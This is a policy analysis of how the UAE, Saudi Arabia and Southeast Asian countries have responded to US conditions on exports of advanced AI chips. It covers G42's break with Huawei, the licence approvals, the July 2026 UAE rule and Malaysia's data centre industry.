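G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to drop its Chinese equipment after the United States demanded it. Since then, the UAE and Saudi Arabia have accepted security and reporting duties. The UAE has also agreed that American companies will run most of its planned computing capacity, and promised to pay for data centres in the United States. Neither country is publicly known to have accepted an off-switch or any other chip-level safeguard.

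In return, both countries have permission to buy tens of thousands of Nvidia's best chips. In July 2026, the United States also stopped requiring individual licences for a short list of buyers in the UAE.

### G42 drops Huawei

G42's chairman and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is also the UAE's national security adviser. The company used to buy servers and other data centre equipment from Huawei. It also worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI and owned about $100 million of shares in TikTok's owner, ByteDance. In October 2023 the United States extended its licence requirement to the UAE. A month later, The New York Times reported that American officials feared China was using its relationship with G42 for espionage.

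G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, announced in December 2023 that the company would phase out its purchases from Huawei. According to ‘We cannot work with both sides’ (Confino, 2023), he said that G42 could not get closer to its American partners while it kept its Chinese ones, and that the Chinese companies were "not leaders in this domain". The second reason is plausible, even though Xiao had an obvious interest in flattering the Americans, because Huawei's best accelerator at the time was the 910B, which is older and weaker than the 910C.

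G42 then sold its Chinese holdings. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House of Representatives' committee on China, had urged the Commerce Department in January 2024 to consider putting the company on the Entity List. He welcomed the sale in February, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

G42's owners probably gave up less in the sale than it appeared. Bloomberg (2024) reported in July that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi company overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon, had taken over management of G42's China fund, which held stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. G42 had cut its ties to these companies, but the same member of the royal family still oversaw the investments. Bloomberg noted that this raised questions about whether the arrangement kept to the spirit of a secret deal that G42 had made with the Biden administration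 in 2023.

### The terms of Microsoft's investment

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake (Microsoft, 2024). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's Azure cloud.

The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a contract between the companies, drawn up in close consultation with the two governments. It commits both to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and customer checks, according to Microsoft (2025). Microsoft also consulted members of Congress from both parties and changed the agreement in response to their suggestions.

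The contract gives Microsoft a reason to watch G42 closely, because a scandal there could endanger Microsoft's own export licences. But Microsoft also owns shares in G42 and supplies it, so it would lose money if it reported a serious breach and the United States cut G42 off. Outsiders cannot easily judge which incentive is stronger, because the full agreement is not public.

The US government supported Microsoft's investment in G42 partly because it offered an alternative to Huawei. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called it a positive development for that reason, according to Lim (2024) in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*. Lim also cites a report that G42 was selling its Chinese stakes in exchange for assured access to American technology.

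G42 announced its break with Huawei in December 2023, but the Commerce Department did not announce an approval for G42 itself to receive American chips until November 2025, 23 months later. Because G42 had given up its Chinese supplier before it had the American chips, it was in a weak position to complain about the wait.

### The May 2025 agreements

President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, the same week his administration announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. The United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for cooperation on AI, and G42 presented plans for a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with one gigawatt. The UAE could reportedly buy 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, of which a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the country.

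At about 1.67 kilowatts per Blackwell chip, ignoring cooling, the campus could power

5,000,000 kW ÷ 1.67 kW ≈ 3 million chips

The UAE would need about six years of purchases at the reported rate to fill it.

The UAE gave up some control over who could use the chips by leaving four-fifths of them with American companies. Most of the computing power would still be on its territory, close to its ministries and businesses. But the American operators would choose whom to serve, subject to US rules, and their head offices could order them to cut off a customer.

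The UAE's promise to match its own data centres with investment in American ones could require a large investment. The first part of the campus is one gigawatt, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centres costs $50 billion to $60 billion. But the UAE would own a share of the American data centres and could earn a return on them, so this condition would cost it much less than the sum invested.

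Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company, Humain, the same week. Nvidia announced that it would supply Humain with several hundred thousand chips over five years, with the 18,000 GB300s as the first order. The kingdom promised to invest $600 billion in the United States across many industries, but it does not appear to have promised to match each data centre as the UAE did.

### The licences arrive late

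The agreements did not authorise any shipments, so buyers spent months waiting for Commerce Department licences. Microsoft received the first licence of Trump's second term for the UAE in September 2025. Smith said that Microsoft had nearly run out of computing capacity there, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025). G42 was still waiting in November, and Smith said nobody could predict how long approval would take. Press reports in October linked the first approvals to progress on the UAE's matching investments, which suggests that Washington treated the money as a precondition.

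Microsoft's licences covered the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, in the form of GB300s. The A100 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the accelerator in the GB300 about 2,250 trillion, so this comes to

60,400 × 312 ÷ 2,250 ≈ 8,400 chips

That was more than double Microsoft's existing stock in the UAE, the equivalent of 21,500 A100s built up under earlier licences.

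G42 and Humain received their approvals on 19 November 2025, the day after Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, visited the White House and signed a defence agreement. Each company could buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

The Commerce Department's statement confirms that the approvals cover 35,000 chips for each company, and Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) also measures them in processors. Some accounts, such as Stratfor's *U.S. Approves Sale of Advanced AI Chips to Saudi, Emirati Tech Companies* (2025), refer to 35,000 servers instead. If the approvals had covered 35,000 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, each company could have bought about 2.5 million chips, or five times the reported yearly total for the whole UAE.

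The 35,000 chips would use about 58 megawatts, a little over 1 percent of the planned campus. They still exceed the AI Diffusion Rule's basic three-year cap of 790 million TPP for the entire UAE. At 36,000 TPP each, they come to

35,000 × 36,000 = 1.26 billion TPP

The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Commerce Department did not describe. It said BIS would monitor compliance and was discussing the requirements with the companies, so the parties may not have settled every detail. Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that people familiar with the approvals declined to give specifics. G42's agreement with Microsoft is probably the best guide to what G42 accepted, because the Commerce Department had little reason to ask for less than the company had already promised. Humain has no comparable public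 agreement.

The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, welcomed the decision and mentioned Emirati investments in American data centres, energy and chip factories alongside the two countries' security ties (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*). Ambassadors rarely criticise a deal on the day they get it, so his statement is little evidence of how much the conditions bothered the Emirati government. But it does suggest that Abu Dhabi regarded its investments as part of the bargain.

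### An approved list for the UAE

On 10 July 2026 the United States let some buyers in the UAE receive advanced chips without a licence. In the rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the UAE to Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE is the group's only member outside the multilateral export control regimes, the agreements through which supplier countries coordinate their controls. Saudi Arabia is not in the group.

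For most countries, this change would have ended the licence requirement for AI chips in practice. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted only a list of approved recipients:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries.

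Other companies can apply to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide. BIS also said it would "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that this statement does not authorise any shipment, so MGX still needs a licence.

The approved companies must still follow the rules on end uses and end users. For example, G42 could not use the exemption to supply computing power for a prohibited military purpose. The November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese-headquartered companies covers data centres anywhere, so it should also apply to G42's.

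G42 and Core42 face a further condition that the American companies do not. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. To keep it, they must either "become U.S. companies" by then or apply for a new authorisation. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define that phrase. The test could be where G42 is registered, where it has its headquarters or who owns most of its shares.

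Five days after the rule took effect, the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors (البيان's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026)). A small sale might leave Sheikh Tahnoon in control and fail to satisfy BIS. A majority sale would be a surprising concession from a government that values having its own AI company, and would intrude on Emirati sovereignty much more than a location check. American ownership could give US authorities lasting influence over the company's managers, customers and data. G42 can avoid this by applying for a new authorisation, but the Commerce Department would decide whether to grant it.

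The rule benefits approved buyers mainly because they no longer have to wait for a decision on each sale. Licences for G42 had been contentious within the US government, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new arrangement rules out such debates. The rule will save little paperwork. BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year across all the goods it covers, saving 25 hours and $950.

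In return, the UAE reaffirmed its investment promises, including the matching investments in American data centres, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

| Step | What the buyer received | Terms that are public | Terms that are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42's break with China, 2023–24 | Hope of continued access to US technology | End of Huawei purchases, sale of Chinese stakes | The 2023 deal with the Biden administration |
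| Microsoft investment, April 2024 | $1.5 billion | Board seat, move to Azure, topics of the assurance agreement | The full agreement |
| UAE framework, May 2025 | Reported access to 500,000 chips a year | Matching investment, cooperation on protecting technology | How the two sides will measure and enforce the promises |
| Approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s each | The existence of security and reporting duties | What the duties are |
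| UAE licence relief, July 2026 | No individual licences for listed buyers | Approved list, end-use rules, expiry date for G42 and Core42 | What counts as becoming a US company |

### What have they kept from China?

Humain has reportedly pledged not to buy Huawei equipment. The pledge binds only Humain, and Huawei still supplies equipment for mobile networks in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Emirati operators kept using Huawei even when US objections to its equipment complicated the UAE's attempt to buy F-35 fighter jets.

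Chinese cloud companies have also stayed in the Gulf. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, and Alibaba has data centres in Dubai and a joint venture in Saudi Arabia. A Saudi ministry could therefore buy Chinese computing services locally, regardless of what Humain has promised.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia also use Chinese AI models. In September 2025, G42 and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, has run DeepSeek's model in its own data centre. Running these models on American chips does not necessarily conflict with the US conditions on those chips or send data to China.

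The Gulf states have given up Chinese technology mainly in the data centres that need American chips, and kept it in several other places. This has preserved some of their ability to turn to Huawei later, because the company already has engineers, offices and customers in the region that could help with an Ascend project.

Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had approached potential customers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia about its older Ascend 910B chips, but was offering only a few thousand and had not completed a sale. Huawei's offer was no substitute for what G42 and Humain wanted. A few months later, each received approval for 35,000 much faster chips.

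### How did the war with Iran change the bargain?

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, a campaign the US government called Operation Epic Fury. Iran retaliated against targets in the Gulf. In early March, Amazon said that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain.

The attacks showed that a large data centre is hard to hide and easy to damage. The Gulf states rely heavily on American weapons and forces for air defence. Huawei can sell them computers, but neither it nor the Chinese government has offered to protect them from Iranian drones. The war therefore made the UAE more dependent on Washington. It also gave the UAE another reason to welcome American companies to its campus, since the US government might do more to defend a site full of American property.

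But the Iran war made Washington more dependent on the UAE as well. The July 2026 rule cites the UAE's "key role" in advancing American interests during the campaign. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* likewise presents the chip exemption as a reward for that help. The rule also made it easier to export military equipment and ended some restrictions on support for the UAE's drone programmes. Offering military help that the United States wanted improved the UAE's bargaining position without any change in the quality of Chinese chips.

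The war does not appear to have stopped work on the Abu Dhabi campus. G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, published in late October. The project's backers had announced the same target in May 2025. The first phase was already under construction when the war began, so its progress is weak evidence about the later phases, for which investors and insurers may now want better terms. Peng Xiao wants to sell AI services abroad from the campus, and foreign customers may ask what happens to their service if fighting resumes. The war's effect on Humain's plans in Saudi Arabia is less clear.

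### Why did they accept?

The Gulf states probably accepted conditions mostly because American chips were better and available in larger numbers. Huawei could not have matched G42's reported share without leaving many of its Chinese customers short. The Chinese technology that the Gulf states kept supports this explanation. They continued to use Huawei in telecoms, where its equipment is competitive, and Chinese models, which are good and often free. They gave way on data centres, where the American advantage was largest. But American officials also pressed hardest on data centres, which could partly explain the pattern.

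The chips' quality does not explain why the United States later eased its terms. If the Gulf had no good alternative, the United States could have kept its strict licensing and waited for the buyers to comply.

G42 made the first concessions under the Biden administration, when it dropped Huawei and sold its Chinese stakes. The United States had just tightened its rules, so softer terms cannot explain these concessions either. The later easing helped make the very large projects possible, because the AI Diffusion Rule would have made it hard for G42 to build at the planned scale.

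The changes look more like an exchange of one set of terms for another than a retreat by Washington. The UAE received more chips and faced less licensing, but it also promised matching investments, and G42 may have to become an American company. Microsoft described the safeguards in its September 2025 licences as "updated and stringent".

Comparing the UAE with Saudi Arabia helps to separate the remaining explanations for the UAE's July 2026 exemption. Both countries could make much the same threat to turn to Huawei, and both received the same number of chips in November 2025. If that threat had won the exemption, Saudi Arabia should have received something similar, but it did not. The UAE differed in its role in the war, which fits the official reasons for the rule.

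The UAE also differed from Saudi Arabia in other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive. G42 had been working under its agreement with Microsoft for more than two years, while Saudi Arabia's Humain was about a year old. The UAE had also made a clearer promise to invest in American data centres. Saudi Arabia could still receive the same treatment, and Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become a template for other partner countries. If Saudi Arabia gets a similar exemption without giving comparable military help, the war will look less important.

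Critics also cite the Emirati royal family's business ties to President Trump's family as an explanation. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said that the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trumps. MGX also used the company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to the CNBC report *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). These ties create a conflict of interest, and the exemption benefits G42 directly. But the administration also had military and commercial reasons to favour the UAE, so outsiders will find it very hard to tell whether it would have decided differently without the ties.

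Huawei may have influenced the bargain most in its early stages. In 2024 American officials supported Microsoft's investment partly because it removed Huawei from G42's data centres, so having Chinese equipment to give up helped G42. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser at the time of the May 2025 agreements, argued that the US should sell to the Gulf so that China would not win the market. His argument is some evidence that the Chinese alternative affected American thinking, even though Huawei could not have supplied the Gulf's large projects in 2025.

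The evidence that the Huawei alternative won the later concessions is much weaker. The July 2026 rule does not mention Chinese competition as a reason, although a government might not admit to conceding under pressure. Neither G42 nor Humain is publicly known to have built an Ascend cluster before negotiating. G42 received its largest concessions more than a year after it had given up Huawei. By then, going back would have broken its promises and risked Microsoft's support.

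## How have Southeast Asian buyers responded to US terms?

Malaysia seemed close to running a national AI project on Huawei's Ascend chips in May 2025 and again in September 2026, but no purchase had been announced by early December 2026. When the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for Malaysia in November 2026, the trade minister told data centre companies to comply. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim refused to accept limits on Chinese investors, but the new rule does not impose any.

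US terms threaten Southeast Asian operators' business with Chinese customers. Many operators in Malaysia and Singapore buy American chips and rent them to Chinese companies, whereas the Gulf's G42 had to give up Chinese suppliers. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, attributes part of the region's appeal to its professed neutrality, which let it supply American computing power to Chinese customers. Operators cannot keep this business by switching to Huawei chips, because Chinese companies come to Malaysia for the Nvidia chips they can't buy at home.

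### The Ascend announcement that lasted a day

On 19 May 2025, six days after BIS issued its warning about Huawei's Ascend chips, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend units by 2026 and be the first to use them on a national scale. The next day, her office told Bloomberg that it was withdrawing her remarks about Huawei, and gave no reason.

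Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had not bought any. The trade ministry said the project belonged to a private company, Skyvast, and the government had neither developed nor endorsed it. Both accounts could be true if Skyvast had planned a purchase but not yet made it. Neither explains why a deputy minister presented a private company's plan as a national one.

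David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote on X that the full Chinese stack, meaning Chinese chips, software and models sold together, had arrived. He added that the administration had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule just in time. The administration had announced that decision a week before Teo spoke, so her speech cannot have caused it.

The quick retraction suggests that Malaysian officials worried about the American reaction, although no public evidence shows that Washington asked for the retraction. A government that wanted to use Huawei as a bargaining tool would have had reason to continue the project for at least a few weeks. Malaysia received no visible concession for dropping the project.

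### Malaysia's own export controls

Malaysia tried to reassure Washington. In early July 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule restricting AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. On 14 July, Malaysia's trade ministry began to require a permit for high-performance US AI chips leaving or passing through the country.

The permit rule did not restrict the data centre business. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and does not make data centres disclose their end users. The Decoder explains that the permit was meant to stop chips from being shipped onward. A Chinese company that rents chips in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, doesn't need one. Malaysia could therefore help the United States curb smuggling without losing Chinese tenants.

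There was probably a good deal of smuggling to stop. Juniewicz shows in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, written for Epoch AI, that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. This gap does not prove smuggling, because customs agencies often count the same trade differently. China generally records imports by country of origin, so a server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong might appear only in the Chinese figures.

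The United States did not issue the draft rule in 2025. Malaysia's permit may have helped, but the two governments were also negotiating tariffs at the time, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

Those talks ended in a trade agreement, which Anwar and President Trump signed in October 2025. Malaysia promised to align itself with US export controls, including those the United States adopts on its own, and to keep Malaysian companies from undermining them. The United States kept its tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19 percent and exempted some products. A month later, China's commerce ministry publicly objected to parts of the agreement.

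It is doubtful whether the export-control clause binds Malaysia now. Both countries had to finish their own legal procedures before the agreement took effect. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law Trump had used for many of his tariffs did not authorise them, which removed much of Malaysia's reason to go ahead with the agreement. But Anwar referred to "existing agreements" with the United States in December 2026, so he may regard some of the agreement's commitments as current.

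Malaysia's promise, whatever its legal status, did not protect the country from chip licensing. About a year later, Malaysia was on BIS's list of countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

### Huawei chips for the sovereign cloud?

In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that Malaysia's government was seriously considering Huawei hardware as the backbone of its 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) sovereign AI cloud (reprinted in Deccan Chronicle as *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, 2026). State-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the project, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. The government was considering the Ascend 910C, a chip BIS had named in its warning.

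*Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) stresses that nobody had signed anything and that the number of chips was unclear. *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) reports that the government had not announced a supplier. The government does not appear to have announced one by early December.

The project is of a kind and size that Ascend chips could plausibly serve. The price of a 910C in Malaysia isn't public, but Huawei was quoting about $37,255 for its newer 950DT in China. If half the budget went on chips at that price, Malaysia could buy

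247,000,000 ÷ 37,255 ≈ 6,600 chips

That is about 1.5 percent of the 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The 910C is probably cheaper than the 950DT, so the order could be somewhat larger. But the 910C had sold out in China, so Huawei would have to put Malaysia ahead of customers at home.

The September report is better evidence of an outside option than Teo's announcement, because it describes a funded government project and a particular chip. But its sources are anonymous officials or advisers, who may have hoped Washington would read it. One person told Bloomberg that the government regarded the choice as purely commercial. Neither the prime minister's office nor the digital ministry commented.

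A possible Huawei purchase can draw a US response. Bloomberg reported that Huawei was competing to build an AI data centre for the Egyptian government, which had prompted Trump's team to work on a rival bid. There is no public sign of a similar US offer to Malaysia. In November, the US imposed the same licence requirement on Malaysia as on Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, none of which was publicly considering a comparable Ascend project.

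If the Huawei option had won Malaysia a concession, its terms should have been better than its neighbours'. The comparison is only mild evidence against Malaysia having had much leverage, because Malaysia was also at the centre of the smuggling allegations, and without that option BIS might have treated it more harshly than Indonesia.

### Who uses Malaysia's data centres?

Malaysia's data centre industry has grown very quickly. During the debate over the AI Diffusion Rule, SemiAnalysis tracked individual sites and counted about 3 gigawatts of computing capacity that companies were building there over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. SemiAnalysis argued that only AI could explain so much capacity in one place.

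Most of the data centre capacity that companies have planned in Malaysia does not exist yet. Teoh puts the country's capacity in November 2026 at 1.4 gigawatts and reports an industry estimate that about half of it serves the Chinese market. The trade minister's figure of 23.5 gigawatts is the combined maximum demand of 117 data centres, so it must include many that are unfinished or unbuilt.

The Chinese share of data center capacity is uncertain because tenants are rarely public. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, estimates from known owners and tenants that 32 percent of capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia together is linked to China (Garcia Herrero 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*). The share would be 63 percent if every unknown tenant were Chinese, which is unlikely. For Malaysia and Thailand, the estimate is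 above 45 percent, close to the figure Teoh reports.

According to TechSpot, Chinese companies typically lease computing power while a local or international operator keeps legal control of the machines. Often one company owns the building, a cloud company installs chips in it, and a Chinese company rents the chips. YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, owns data centres and is also one of Nvidia's cloud partners. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under investigation over possible diversion, has been a tenant.

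The largest known example is ByteDance's deal with a cloud company called Aolani. In March 2026, w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance would use 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani. Aolani was then running only about $100 million worth of hardware. It had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and Nvidia had no objection to the new deal, which complied with the export rules of the time.

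At 36,000 TPP per chip, the planned cluster comes to

36,000 × 36,000 ≈ 1.3 billion TPP

This cluster would be about 108 times the November rule's threshold of 12 million TPP, so ByteDance could not get under it with modest cuts.

The Malaysian government, the operators and the Chinese tenants want different things from Washington. Malaysian ministers want investment from both powers and could accept American tenants replacing Chinese ones. A diversified operator such as YTL has other possible customers and needs future Nvidia shipments, so it has good reason to follow US rules. Aolani is in a worse position, because a clean record with BIS is worth much less to it if it can't rent new chips to ByteDance.

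ByteDance mainly wants computing power and has no particular reason to stay in Malaysia without it. It could train on Ascend chips in China, so a Malaysian operator that installed them would offer it little. A few Chinese companies might rent Ascend chips abroad because they are scarce in China, but Huawei would first have to export some of that limited supply.

### From "no credible evidence" to a warning in two weeks

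Malaysia's position on Megaspeed changed quickly in November 2026. On 10 November, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later, his ministry denied having cleared the company and said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported AI chips.

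The United States announced its new rule on 16 November. On 18 November, Johari said data centres should comply, according to *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. He planned to ask Washington how the licences and services to third parties would work, and then to inform all 117 approved projects. Malaysia was by then investigating Megaspeed's local unit, though Johari said he had still seen no evidence of illegal re-exports. Megaspeed denies the allegations.

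On 24 November, the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry responded by having the country's investment agency tell data centre operators not to host these companies, lease them space or provide them with services. This went further than asking Malaysian companies to obey US law.

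Washington does not seem to have offered Malaysia anything for this. The Commerce Department had threatened countries that tolerate evasion, and Malaysia had a multibillion-dollar data centre industry to protect. In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data centre and cloud investment, 35 percent of all approved investment. The United States was the largest foreign investor across all industries, with about 60 billion ringgit, followed by China and Singapore with about 38 billion each.

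The United States needs Malaysia's cooperation because American officials can't search Malaysian warehouses on their own authority. In an interview published on 24 November, Anwar said that foreign investors who want government help to safeguard their supply chains should pay for it: "We are getting smart as a business". Any leverage Malaysia has over the November rule may come more from its customs officers than from the option of buying Huawei chips. So far, though, the government has helped without Washington meeting any public demand for something in return.

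### What did Anwar accept?

Anwar told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but not similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere. He had explained this position to Trump at a recent meeting in Manila, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said the condition was that chips American companies produce in Malaysia "cannot be exported to other countries except the US".

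The November rule covers advanced chips going into Malaysia and renting those chips to companies with Chinese headquarters. It does not require anyone to send chips made in Malaysia to the United States. The nearest provision tightens the checks on foundries that make advanced chips for designers in certain countries. That could affect a Malaysian chip designer, but it doesn't match Anwar's description.

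Anwar may have been describing a separate demand made in the trade talks, since he mentioned negotiations and existing agreements. He may also have confused making chips with re-exporting them. A week earlier, AsiaOne's *US chip curbs won't impact Malaysia's China ties, PM says* (2026) quoted him as accepting a condition that American companies "cannot export to China", which is closer to US policy.

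Anwar's refusal does not clearly conflict with the November rule. He rejected any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and producing chips for their own markets. The rule allows both, at least if the companies make the chips without controlled American technology. It does restrict Chinese companies' access to American accelerators in Malaysian data centres, and he did not say in his answer whether he would resist that.

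The ministry's instructions to operators are therefore a better guide to Malaysian policy than the prime minister's speech. Anwar could tell voters that he had defended Malaysia's independence while his government helped enforce American controls. He also admitted that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. He was talking about accepting conditions on American investment in general, but he would be unlikely to say this if he believed Malaysia had a strong alternative to American companies.

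Anwar said in the November interview that China had raised no concerns about Malaysia's technology arrangements with the United States. But the Chinese commerce ministry had raised objections a year earlier. Those objections may have been resolved since then, or Anwar may have preferred not to mention the dispute shortly before he met President Xi Jinping.

### Nvidia stops the servers

Ten days after the United States announced the rule, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) reports that Dell and Supermicro, which make servers with Nvidia's chips, had told buyers their orders could not go ahead. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries*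 (2026) notes that the New York Times independently reported the halt.

Nvidia's halt appears to go further than the law, which requires a licence but does not forbid sales. It isn't clear whether Nvidia also held back orders for American cloud companies, which don't need a licence. Its caution is understandable, since the rule had come into force only a week earlier and one cloud executive complained that there was no guidance on how to apply.

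The Financial Times' sources could not say whether the halt was temporary, and by early December there was no public sign that shipments had resumed. Nvidia can probably withstand a delay, but a few months without servers could ruin a Malaysian cloud company with a loan to repay.

Lenders had become nervous even before the rule appeared. Banking executives told Teoh in mid-November that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months. YTL Power, which owns YTL's data centre business, had lost 5.5 billion ringgit, an eighth of its market value, in a week as investors worried about its exposure to Megaspeed. YTL Power denied a media report that its data centres had helped Chinese customers access Nvidia chips (Tanner, *YTL denies report that its data centre gave China access*).

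After the rule, banks reportedly halted about $500 million in loans to Aolani, a fifth of the value of its planned ByteDance cluster. CNBC also found more used Nvidia chips for sale. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the region's signed future capacity "may not happen", partly because operators had reserved electricity for Chinese clients who may never arrive. That is one anonymous person's guess, but it is consistent with Garcia Herrero's estimates of Chinese demand.

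Some of the slowdown may have begun earlier. Teoh gives data centre approvals of 95.8 billion ringgit for the first half of 2026, so the third quarter added

123.5 − 95.8 = 27.7 billion ringgit

The first two quarters averaged about 48 billion each. Large projects make these figures volatile, so one weak quarter proves little. *Malaysia to adjust foreign investment criteria for data centres amid industry reset* (Tanner) reports that the government was also reconsidering its incentives for data centres because it saw limited value in rewarding big spenders. The whole decline therefore can't be blamed on Washington.

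The damage also reaches companies outside Malaysia. Garcia Herrero counts $48 billion in syndicated loans for data centres in Southeast Asia since 2023, of which the region's banks provided 31 percent, European banks 19 percent and Chinese banks 12 percent. American private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators and are considering selling all four. American ownership may not exempt the operators' tenants, because the rule is based on where the company receiving the chips has its headquarters. A Malaysian cloud company in an American-owned building would still need a licence.

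Operators that mainly host social media or online shopping may lose less. Mustaffa's industry sources said such services could spare some data centres the worst effects, and the rule exempts recommender systems.

### How do the neighbours compare?

Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand face the same new licence requirement as Malaysia. Vietnam has needed licences since 2023.

| Country | Reliance on US chips | Chinese customers and investors | Huawei's presence |
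|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | High; YTL is an Nvidia cloud partner | About half of data centre capacity | Helps to build the second 5G network; candidate for the sovereign cloud |
| Singapore | High; Singtel is an Nvidia cloud partner | Many Chinese companies have regional offices or rent computing power there | Small in 5G; runs a cloud region |
| Indonesia | High; Indosat is an Nvidia cloud partner | Some large rentals, reported or proposed | Major telecoms supplier; cloud region since 2022 |
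| Thailand | High; Siam AI is an Nvidia cloud partner | More than 45 percent of capacity | Telecoms supplier; cloud data centres since 2018 |
| Vietnam | High for AI; FPT builds on Nvidia chips | Smaller data centre market | Long kept out of 5G, with some recent contracts |

Singapore has been the most careful to set limits on its cooperation. Its government says it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, although it acts against companies that deceive their suppliers. Singaporean police arrested nine people in 2025 over suspected chip smuggling. When Megaspeed became a scandal in November 2026, the authorities said publicly that they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in an earlier investigation. Singapore could make this complaint more easily than Malaysia because it has a longer record of enforcement.

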